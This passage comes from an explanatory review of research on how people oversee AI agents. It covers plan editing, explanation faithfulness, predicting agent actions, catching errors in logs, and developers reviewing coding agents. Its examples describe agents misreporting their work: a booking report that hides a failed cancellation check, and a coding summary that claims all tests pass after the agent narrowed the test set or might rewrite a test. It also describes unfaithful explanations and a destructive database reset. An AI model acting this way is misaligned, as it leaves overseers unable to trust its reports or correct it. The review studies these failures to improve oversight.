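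The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. Many edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their preferences. This is a different benefit from catching mistakes. The traveller may not notice that a plan ignores the cancellation terms, but she can easily add that she wants a quiet room. The study by He and colleagues couldn't measure this benefit because each of its tasks had one correct result.

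Zeyu He and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people can repair plans. Thirteen people at an industrial research lab worked on eight questions each, starting from plans that could contain errors. They used a basic editor for half of the questions and a more advanced one for the rest, which could also merge or split steps automatically and rewrite a selected part of the plan. People made slightly better plans with the basic editor, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Still, people liked automatic merging and splitting, which took less mental effort than manual changes.

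As people gained experience, they trusted these automatic features more but checked results less and increasingly accepted whatever looked plausible. The researchers attribute this to fatigue. Sessions lasted from 70 minutes to almost three hours, so the problem may be greater for someone who supervises agents all day than for someone booking a single trip.

Ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan thoroughly before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. Running the plan early makes sense for actions that can be undone, since more people noticed the problem in the currency task after the agent had acted than when they read the plan. It is a bad approach for actions that can't be undone, such as booking a non-refundable hotel room.

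### When the agent departs from the plan

Even if the user approves a good plan, the agent may carry it out wrongly. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of the 717 runs with a perfect plan gave a wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in the wrong details. In 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some point, and in 2.6%, it chose the wrong kind of action.

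Wrong details are hard to detect by comparing the agent's actions with the plan, because the steps still match. The traveller's agent set the free-cancellation filter and booked a cheap room, so she could tick off every step and still have a room she can't cancel. The progress bar that Magentic-UI shows during a task has the same problem, because it counts completed steps and the agent itself decides when a step is complete.

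Researchers need firmer rules to decide whether an agent followed its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) sets out instructions for an automated judge:

- A step counts as completed only if actions or results in the trajectory support it. A mention in the agent's reasoning is not enough.
- Extra actions and repeated attempts don't count against the agent, unless they replace a planned step or prevent its completion.
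- If the agent explicitly revises the remaining plan, the judge compares its later actions with the revised version.

These rules measure whether agents do what they declared, not whether the plan was good or the task succeeded. They also don't measure whether agents do what the user approved. The booking agent could change "free cancellation" to "lowest price" halfway through, follow the new plan exactly and still get a full score. An extra action, such as adding travel insurance, might not affect its score either, although the traveller would want to know about it.

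Making agents follow their plans more closely has drawbacks too. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four language models and eight variations of a plan. The researchers gave the agent these plans as instructions, so no user had to judge them. A standard plan helped the agent solve more problems, and repeating it during the task made the agent violate it less and succeed more often. But a poor plan was worse than no plan. Since people often approve poor plans, an agent that follows them rigidly could do more harm than one that adapts.

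Some departures from the plan are clearly useful, for example when the planned hotel turns out to be full. Two participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study appreciated that the agent adapted its plan after running into errors, but they and a third participant were disappointed that it hadn't taken up their own changes. Having to approve every change to the plan is also tiresome, and three people thought it excessive to have to approve a change they had just requested.

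Users can lose trust in an agent that acts without their approval. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) contrasts an agent that asks before adding a study session to a user's calendar with one that adds the session and then reports it. In the paper's human study, a single intervention that didn't fit what the user wanted sharply reduced trust. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used an agent that sent emails and wrote files without showing them first. The students' reactions depended more on whether an action could be undone than on how much was at stake.

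These reactions suggest that agents should ask for approval just before actions that can't be undone, as Magentic-UI tries to do. For the traveller, that means just before payment. She approved a plan to search for free cancellation, but the agent hadn't yet chosen a rate. By then, it can show her the exact room, price and cancellation terms, and she can check these against her request without knowing how it reached them.

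## Do displayed plans and reasons let users predict what an agent will do?

The traveller can approve a room just before payment without predicting anything, because the agent shows her its choice. But to leave the agent alone all afternoon, she needs to know in advance what it will do if, for example, the planned hotel is full.

Researchers in automated planning, where a program searches for the best sequence of actions, distinguish between finding an agent's behaviour reasonable and being able to predict it. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) calls behaviour explicable if it matches what the observer expects for the task, and predictable if someone who has seen the first part can correctly say how it will continue. The traveller may find it reasonable that the agent is looking for hotels near the venue, but wrongly expect it to ask her before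 spending more than €150 a night.

### Supplying the missing fact

Earlier planning systems mostly explained their plans in terms of their own knowledge. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called this a soliloquy. They argued that users often have a different model of the task, meaning different beliefs about the facts, goals or possible actions. They proposed that an explanation should therefore change the user's model until the agent's plan is the best one in it, a process they called model reconciliation.

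Suppose the agent finds two hotels with refundable rooms and books hotel B, although hotel A is cheaper. The traveller's flight lands at 10.40 p.m.

| | Traveller's model | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel A, two nights | €280 | €280 |
| Hotel B, two nights | €296 | €296 |
| Hotel A's reception | Open all night | Closes at 10 p.m. |
| Hotel B's gym | Open | Closed for repairs |
| Best choice | A | B |

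An explanation is complete if it meets this condition:

Cost of the agent's plan in the user's updated model = lowest cost of any workable plan in that model

The two models differ in two facts, but the agent only needs to tell the traveller that hotel A's reception closes at 10 p.m. She can then see that hotel A won't work and that hotel B is the cheapest choice left. Telling her about the gym as well would be accurate but wouldn't affect the choice.

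The shortest explanation may no longer justify the traveller's booking once she learns something else. Suppose the agent later explains a colleague's booking by mentioning that hotel A has a key box for late arrivals. Unless it adds that the box is out of order this week, her booking will look wrong again. Planning researchers have defined explanations that remain valid whatever the agent explains later. These may have to include more facts.

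A minimal explanation is also of limited use for predicting what an agent will do, because it includes only what justifies one plan. If hotel B fills up, the traveller can guess that the agent still won't book hotel A, but she can't tell whether it will choose a more expensive hotel, look for an earlier flight or ask her.

### Testing model reconciliation with people

In a later paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. In the first study, participants played the robot. They had a planned route and the correct map of a damaged building. Their teammate had an outdated map. For each of 12 routes, participants marked changes on the teammate's map to show that the route would work and was the best available.

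Twelve participants received only these instructions and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers told another ten to use as little information as possible, and this group mostly marked the smallest set of changes that made the route the best one. The paper concludes that people prefer minimal explanations when communication is limited, but the researchers had told the second group to be brief. Participants in both groups were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

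In the second study, 27 people took the teammate's role. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and judged whether it was the best route or merely a workable one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also pass without losing points or give up 5 points for an explanation.

People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly, but "best" was the correct answer after most explanations, so this is weak evidence that they used what the explanations said. On five maps, however, one kind of explanation showed only that the route would work, not that it was the best. People generally chose the right answer there too, which suggests that they were using the content of the explanations.

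Neither study measured how well users could predict an agent's actions. A participant who learned that rubble blocked a corridor could see why the robot had gone around it, but the researchers didn't ask where the robot would go if another corridor were blocked.

A robot can also avoid the need to explain by choosing the route the person expects, even if a better one exists. The second study shows how much this can cost:

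| Route | Average number of map changes to explain | Average cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the robot's map | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the person's map | None | 16 |

Matching people's expectations completely made the routes almost three times as costly. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, even though these routes were the best on the participants' own maps. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that the method assumes people are perfectly rational, but real people can't always work out which route is best.

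### Why the method doesn't transfer easily to language-model agents

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method also assumes the agent knows the user's model. The booking agent, however, can only guess that the traveller thinks the reception is open all night.

The method also needs an explicit model of the task that a program can compare with the user's model. The robot's planner had one, but a language-model agent usually doesn't. In addition, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent designs make language models competent planners.

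A language-model agent's explanation can tell users a relevant fact they didn't know, but it may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the agent's actual reason. Suppose an agent booked hotel B because B came first in the search results, but explained the choice to the traveller by citing hotel A's reception hours. Those hours justify the booking, so she has good reason to approve it. But she will probably expect the agent to check reception hours next time, and it may not.

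### Predicting answers to related questions

Researchers can test this kind of expectation by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can predict a system's outputs in related cases after reading its explanation for one case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for free-form written explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does say that, the explanation let the reader predict its output correctly, even though the explanation is false.

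The test leaves out related questions on which the explanation has no bearing. For the rest:

Precision = predictions that match the model's answer ÷ all predictions

A second measure, generality, is higher when an explanation applies to a wider variety of questions. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" would apply to more kinds of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

Explanations can be true and still have low precision. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

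Precision on yes-or-no questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. It was similar whether the models wrote their reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards. Precision was also almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012), so readers could barely use plausibility to judge whether an explanation would help them predict the model.

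These percentages don't show how much the explanations helped, because there was no comparison with people who predicted without them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that people may rely on their own knowledge of the world rather than the explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, someone who knew all the right answers could have predicted the models' answers about 76% of the time without reading the explanations.

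Precision also varies with the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people check whether the points in GPT-4 Turbo's explanations also appeared in its outputs for related cases. The share that did was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. A rule such as "include the key event" applies to many articles, while a single symptom may change medical advice.

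### More confidence, little more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

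| Follow-up question | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

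According to the paper, explanations help people anticipate the model's behaviour, but the evidence for this is weak. A rough calculation that treats all the predictions as independent puts the change in accuracy between a 3-point drop and a 7-point gain. People became much more confident in their predictions, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five, although the predictions were hardly more accurate. Practice may account for part of the rise in confidence, since the explanations always came in the second phase.

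Explanations helped when they gave a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but they could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The paper gives this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

People were least accurate on questions that changed an assumption, such as what would happen if France had a president instead of a king. Even with explanations, they predicted these answers less accurately than if they had tossed a coin. One participant complained that the explanation held only if all the conditions were right, and the follow-up question had changed one. Users who leave an agent unsupervised face a similar difficulty when the situation changes.

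### What newer models' explanations reveal

The largest recent test, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its judgement of a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

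Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanation removes 10 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 33%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the researchers reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces instead of explanations. Hong and Roth's overall figures for people give a gain of only about 5%, but their study used different questions and an older model.

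Much of the benefit may not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced the GPT-5 models' explanations with ones from other companies' models that had given the same answer, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Models' own explanations do seem to contain something extra, since they helped more in all five model families, but a plausible argument for the same answer was nearly as useful.

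Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

People may not benefit from explanations as much as the predictor models do. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised language models' scores by about 15 to 30 points and people's by two points. These scores aren't fully comparable because the models could decline to guess. But on the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time.

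Developers could train models to write more informative traces. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded traces that allowed another model to predict the answer to a changed question. The training produced a 35-point improvement in detecting whether a planted hint had influenced the answer, but only about a 2-point improvement in predicting answers after more general changes, such as asking the same question about something else. Training can therefore make traces much better at revealing a known kind of influence while leaving them almost as poor a guide to other behaviour.

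### Predicting an agent's next action

An agent's next action may depend on a goal that its current action doesn't reveal. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rescue robot moving east. It may be about to clear some rubble, or it may be exploring every room first. An observer who sees a reason such as "exploring unvisited rooms" can tell which is more likely.

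Participants in one study predicted agents' future actions more accurately after reading explanations that a language model wrote from a decision tree, which the researchers had fitted to the agents' behaviour. But the agents followed fairly simple rules on a grid. The result supports explanations based on what an agent has repeatedly done, which may differ from the agent's own account of its reasons.

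Users can also predict the rest of a plan from parts of it. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants saw 12 scenarios with a warehouse robot and predicted its plan as it revealed more steps. When the robot gave the most informative steps first, their predictions reached a hit ratio of 0.85 after about two actions, or 20% of the plan. When it gave them in another order, participants needed almost the whole plan to do as well. They were predicting the plan itself, but a language-model agent may carry out even a perfect plan wrongly, as in the experiment by He and colleagues.

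People may also overestimate how closely an AI's behavior will match stated intentions. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people gave a chatbot instructions and then predicted from them how it would behave. Compared with measurements of the model's internal activity, they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. Users who read an agent's plan could be too optimistic in the same way, though the study didn't test plans.

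None of these experiments had people predict a language-model agent's next action from its plan or trajectory. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) came closest. In one of its studies, 25 people watched 20 steps of another person's behaviour and predicted the next five actions, and a further study used scripted agents. For language-model agents doing household chores, computer programs rather than people made the predictions.

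The evidence on predicting failure is also indirect. He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a plan, but not at which step the agent would fail, and they didn't compare people who saw the plan with people who saw only the request. Several basic quantities therefore remain unmeasured:

- how much a plan, step rationale or trace improves predictions of the next tool call
- whether people can predict that a run will fail, and where
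- whether they can predict what the agent will do when a condition changes
- whether watching several earlier runs would help more than reading the current plan

An experiment could measure the third of these by showing people the booking agent's plan and telling them that the chosen hotel has just filled up. They would estimate how likely the agent is to exceed the budget, give up free cancellation, choose a hotel further away or ask the traveller. Another group would make the same estimates without seeing the plan.

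The researchers would need to run the agent many times, because it may act differently each time. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer could have achieved only 77.8% of the possible improvement in prediction, because the model sometimes answered the same question differently. If the booking agent asks the traveller in 60% of runs and exceeds the budget in the other 40%, a user who expects it to ask has correctly predicted its most likely action, but she would still need to supervise its purchases.

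## Does watching an agent's activity help users catch its errors?

A user who can't predict what an agent will do can still supervise it, either by watching it work or by checking its record afterwards. Several studies have tested how well people do this with agents that browse the web or operate a computer. People usually missed a third or more of the wrong results, even when researchers asked them to judge a finished result and gave them several minutes. New displays saved some time and made people more confident, but there is little sign that they helped catch more errors.

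### One mistake from the log to the final report

An agent's log can combine several kinds of record. Magentic-UI shows its planned steps, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser, and screenshots taken at regular intervals. Some agents also show short status messages about what they are currently doing.

Suppose the traveller's agent books her Vienna hotel again, and this time it tries to check the cancellation terms:

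| Screenshot | Action | Step rationale | Status message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results, "free cancellation" ticked | Sets filter, sorts by price | "The user needs free cancellation." | "Finding refundable hotels" |
| Hotel page with two rates, €138 and €161 | Opens the cheapest hotel | "This is within walking distance." | "Comparing rates" |
| Blank pop-up window | Clicks "Rate conditions", page doesn't load | "The conditions didn't load. The filter was on, so I'll continue." | "Checking cancellation terms" |
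| Top half of the payment page | Selects Saver rate, pays €276 | "€138 is under the limit." | "Booking your room" |

The agent then reports that it has booked a room at €138 a night with free cancellation.

The third row shows where the booking went wrong, but only the action and the rationale reveal that the check failed. Someone who follows the status messages will think the agent has read the terms. The last screenshot doesn't show the words "non-refundable", which are further down the payment page. The final report leaves out the failed check and repeats the traveller's request as if the agent had met it.

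Usually, only a minority of an agent's steps help users check its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 web-agent runs by hand. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three contained anything a user would need to verify the answer. The rest included page loads, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

### Supervising an agent at work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Participants could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again. These are the results of the attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems:

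| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

About half of the 31 attempts therefore ended with a wrong result despite supervision. The study doesn't show how many errors supervision prevented, because nobody ran the same tasks without it. Mozannar and colleagues report that three-quarters of the participants in the same sessions found the system easy to use, so a good usability rating is weak evidence that people get correct results.

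*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. The study tested dark patterns, designs that push people into choices against their interests, such as a box already ticked to accept advertising. The 22 participants did eight web tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings, letting the video play to approve the agent's actions and skipping ahead to object.

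People avoided dark patterns 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% of the time when they supervised the agent, averaged over 16 kinds of dark pattern. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Each of these figures comes from only about 11 people.

The comparison is between people working alone and people with an agent, so it also can't show how much of the improvement came from the supervisors rather than from the agent's own behaviour. Supervisors also often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, which could count as avoiding the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed it. They reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone.

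Tang and colleagues attribute this to narrowed attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's text and its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which Tang and colleagues argue left them less attention for the web page.

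### Checking a finished run

In a later experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, another 12 employees each judged eight finished runs, half of which had produced a wrong answer. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per run. They had the Magentic-UI log for every run. For four of the runs, they also had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the relevant text and screenshots.

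| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per run | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Time when people missed the error | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
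| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports that accuracy rose slightly with the checklist, from 73% to 77%. The counts in the table, which follow from the paper's percentages and average ratings, show that the whole gain came from people accepting two more correct answers. They caught the same number of errors with either display. They may have caught them faster with the checklist, but the confidence interval for this effect includes zero.

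With the ordinary log, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so they could have found some of their mistakes by rechecking the answers they felt unsure about. With the checklist, that difference in confidence disappeared. This is a worrying effect for a display meant to help people check, but its size is very uncertain because the result is based on only 11 missed errors per display.

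People who missed an error had spent about as long on the agent's run as people who caught one, so haste doesn't explain the misses. Those who missed one often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked an error elsewhere. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people who oversaw coding agents and ran tests that couldn't expose the fault.

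Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, lets users check an agent's work more directly. It identifies the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms, so users can correct a setting and see what changes. Fourteen people used HANSEL to check four finished runs. For another four, they had only the agent's answer, source links and log, which HANSEL also included. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes to submit the right answer.

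When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. HANSEL cut the average time for a correct submission from 168 seconds to 130. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of seven, but that average covers both right and wrong submissions, so it doesn't show how sure people were when they were mistaken.

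Without HANSEL, participants went back to the web to find the right answer in 40 of their 42 correct submissions. One participant repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. The log helped them retrace the agent's work, but they rarely relied on it alone. With HANSEL, they finished half of their correct submissions without leaving the display.

### Full logs and shorter displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested three ways of condensing a log. Twelve people judged three finished runs per display, two of them wrong and one correct, and could open the full log at any time.

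| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's main actions | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each display was used with different tasks, so the differences may reflect how hard the errors were to find. There was also no group that saw only the full log. But participants' comments suggest why a tidy overview could be risky. When they accepted wrong answers, they often explained that the agent's approach looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart can show that the traveller's agent took the sensible steps of searching, comparing rates and booking, without showing that it misunderstood one of the rates.

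The checklist covers the requirements the result has to meet, which is closer to what the user needs to know. However, some participants found the checklist hard to relate to what the agent had done, and they opened the full log more often with it than with the other displays. On average, participants liked the full log least of the four displays but ranked it best for checking an answer.

A better display can also improve people's understanding of a run without necessarily helping them catch errors. *AgentGUI* (2026) asked eight people questions about what agents had done, including how the agents had spent their time and what they had produced. People answered 93% correctly with a specialised interface and 80% with a comparison interface. But the questions told them what to look for, whereas the traveller has to think to ask whether the rate conditions loaded.

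### Watching live or checking afterwards

None of these studies compared watching runs live with checking similar runs afterwards, and their error rates can't be compared with each other because the tasks and measures differ. A user watching live can stop the agent before it pays, but one who checks afterwards has the final answer, can read at their own pace and knows which parts of the run mattered.

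Users supervising an agent live also have to look at the right moment to catch an error. Only two of the 12 people in the aquarium task noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, an assumption that affected the ticket price. One noticed because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching. Most participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked, partly because it was slow.

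An unusually long run may be a reason to check an agent's answer, even for a user who isn't reading the log. On a set of tasks on real websites, Mozannar and colleagues found that Magentic-UI's median running time was 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, probably because it tried several approaches before giving a wrong answer. Users might instead trust an answer more after a long run, since people in Buell and Norton's experiments valued a service more when they could see it working.

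### Progress messages during long tasks

Progress messages can make a wait more pleasant without helping users catch mistakes. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested such messages with 45 people recruited through a car company. Participants sat in a mock car and gave a voice assistant eight requests, half of them while keeping a simulated car in its lane. One request was to find a contact's address in an email, navigate there, and add a charging stop if the battery would run low.

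The tasks took 26 or 45 seconds. In half of them, the assistant displayed "I am planning…" and stayed silent until it gave its final answer. In the others, it announced steps and results every five seconds, both aloud and on a screen, and then gave a shorter final answer. The effects of these messages, measured as the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, were:

| Rating | Effect of progress messages |
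|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1.01 |
| User experience | 0.54 |
| Trust | 0.38 |
| Workload | −0.26 |

People felt the assistant was faster even though the tasks took exactly as long. Their workload was also lower, which is more surprising because they had more messages to follow, sometimes while steering.

Kirmayr and colleagues measured only ratings, so their study provides no evidence about whether users catch errors. They scripted every response and told participants that the study wasn't about the AI's performance. Trust rose even though the assistant did the same work in both versions. The study also had no version with a simple message such as "working on it", so participants may have valued seeing that the assistant was working more than the information it gave them.

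A status message could help a driver catch an error if it revealed a misunderstanding, such as a search for a bakery when she had asked for a McDonald's. But the message "checking cancellation terms" would falsely reassure a traveller if the page with the terms never loaded. Even a driver who notices a problem may not be ready to deal with it. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that people can be willing to delegate to a system even when they are unable to take back control.

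### Why errors get through

The most obvious difficulty is length, and researchers have measured how much of a log is irrelevant. But no study has varied a log's length while keeping the error the same, so we don't know how many errors people miss because of length. The checklist and HANSEL results suggest that helping users find the relevant parts saves time but may not be enough for them to see what is wrong. These runs were also short, and the problem could be much worse in a run with hundreds of steps.

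People may also stop paying attention when an agent is usually right. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants admitted to switching off mentally when using such systems. The experiments on finished runs can't measure this, because at least half of the answers were wrong and the researchers had asked people to judge them. In Kirmayr and colleagues' interviews, people wanted fewer messages once an assistant had proved reliable, but more detail for unfamiliar or important requests. That would make supervision easier, but the system would have to recognise which requests need attention.

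Even if attention didn't fade, checking for rare errors would take a long time. Suppose one booking in 20 is wrong, and people spend 233 seconds on each booking and catch 54% of the errors, as they did with the ordinary Magentic-UI log. They would then spend more than two hours checking for each error they caught. At that detection rate, a check that would be worth €14 to the traveller if it always revealed the mistake would be worth only about €7.50.

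Users can miss an agent's unstated assumptions, though the direct evidence comes from very few people. In six of the 12 completed aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw the agent's assumptions change with a website's layout. It assumed the family lived in Washington State when a children's museum listed all its prices on one page, but not when the aquarium required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. A log of clicks won't show that the agent left a box unticked unless something draws attention to it.

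Researchers have mostly argued, rather than shown, that a final report is dangerous when it omits a failed step. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent reports in its summary that a product meets every condition, although it never managed to apply the right filters. The closest observed case comes from the pizza task, where the log listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. No experiment has compared reports that mention a failed step with reports that leave it out.

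Failed attempts clutter a log, but they can be the only sign of a problem. Zhang and colleagues excluded them when marking useful steps, and HANSEL leaves out abandoned plans and pages that wouldn't open. Leaving them out makes sense if the agent later found the information elsewhere. If it didn't, the traveller would have to notice that none of the remaining pages shows the cancellation terms. Park and colleagues' participants found omissions less often than any other type of error.

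The checklist could mark a requirement as unknown, which would be correct for free cancellation after the pop-up failed to load. But the researchers filled in the checklist from what the agent reported. If the agent wrote that the rate was refundable, the checklist would show a green tick beside free cancellation, and the traveller would have even less reason to open the hotel's terms.

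## How do developers review a coding agent's steps, logs and diffs?

Developers should be the users best able to make good use of an agent's displays. Unlike a traveller checking a booking, a developer can see in the program's files exactly what the agent changed, and can run tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Many developers also use agents every day and know how software fails.

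### Following one bug fix

Suppose a hotel website promises free cancellation up to and including a certain day, but charges guests who cancel on that day. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The refund code uses a function called `is_before` to compare the cancellation date with the deadline. Group bookings use the same function, but groups must cancel before the deadline day. The agent changes the function, which fixes the reported problem but mistakenly gives groups an extra day to cancel for free.

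| Display | What the developer might see | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "1. Find the date check. 2. Include the last day. 3. Run the tests." | How the agent interpreted the request, before it changes anything |
| Permission prompt | "Allow this command? reset_test_database" | A command that would wipe data colleagues are using, while there is time to refuse it |
| Running log | "Ran all tests: 61 passed, 1 failed (group refunds). Ran guest refund tests: 12 passed." | The failed test, and the agent's switch to a smaller set of tests |
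| Final test output | "12 passed" | How the code behaved when it ran, whatever the agent says about it |
| Agent's summary | "Guests can now cancel free of charge on the last day. All tests pass." | Whether the claimed result matches the request |
| Diff | In `is_before`, `day < deadline` becomes `day <= deadline` | The exact change, and that it is in a shared function |

A diff shows the lines a change adds to and removes from a program. This one includes every changed line, but it is easy to misjudge because it doesn't show the group-booking code that also calls `is_before`. The change looks like an obvious correction to anyone who doesn't know the program well. A developer who does might remember the group-booking code, or wonder why a function with that name now accepts the deadline day itself.

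The most direct evidence of the mistake is the failed group test in the log. The final test output leaves it out, and the summary is false because the agent never fixed that failure. The diff is sometimes more useful than the log. If the agent had rewritten the group test so that it passed, the diff would show the altered test, while the last line of the log would report 62 passes. Neither the diff nor the final test output would show that the agent had reset the database, because that command doesn't change the program.

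### What developers say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used coding agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight:

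| Kind of oversight | Examples |
|---|---|
| Control in advance | Writing standing instructions, listing things the agent may never delete |
| Planning together | Revising the agent's plan, splitting work into small tasks, writing the most important lines of code |
| Watching live | Reading the log or reasoning trace, stopping the agent |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reading the diff, running tests, asking another model to check |

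Developers in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards and rarely watched it live. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because participants gave agents small tasks, which often took a minute or less and left little to watch. If so, the finding may not apply to developers who now leave an agent running for hours.

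The developers who looked for problems during a run relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long running time. One noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things he hadn't asked for. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so another developer would stop it, rewrite his request and start again.

How carefully the developers reviewed an agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would make decisions based on his knowledge of how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A third sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's.

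Participants named two main difficulties with reviewing. The first was that they understood code less well when they hadn't written it. One participant wanted to make a very small change, something like adjusting a font size, but first had to spend quite a while working out the agent's code. The second was that each correction meant another review. If the hotel developer notices the problem with groups and asks the agent to fix it, she has to check the whole change again, because the agent may have altered something else.

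These are developers' own accounts of what they do, not observations of them at work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The division into before, during and after came partly from the interview questions.

### Four rules of thumb

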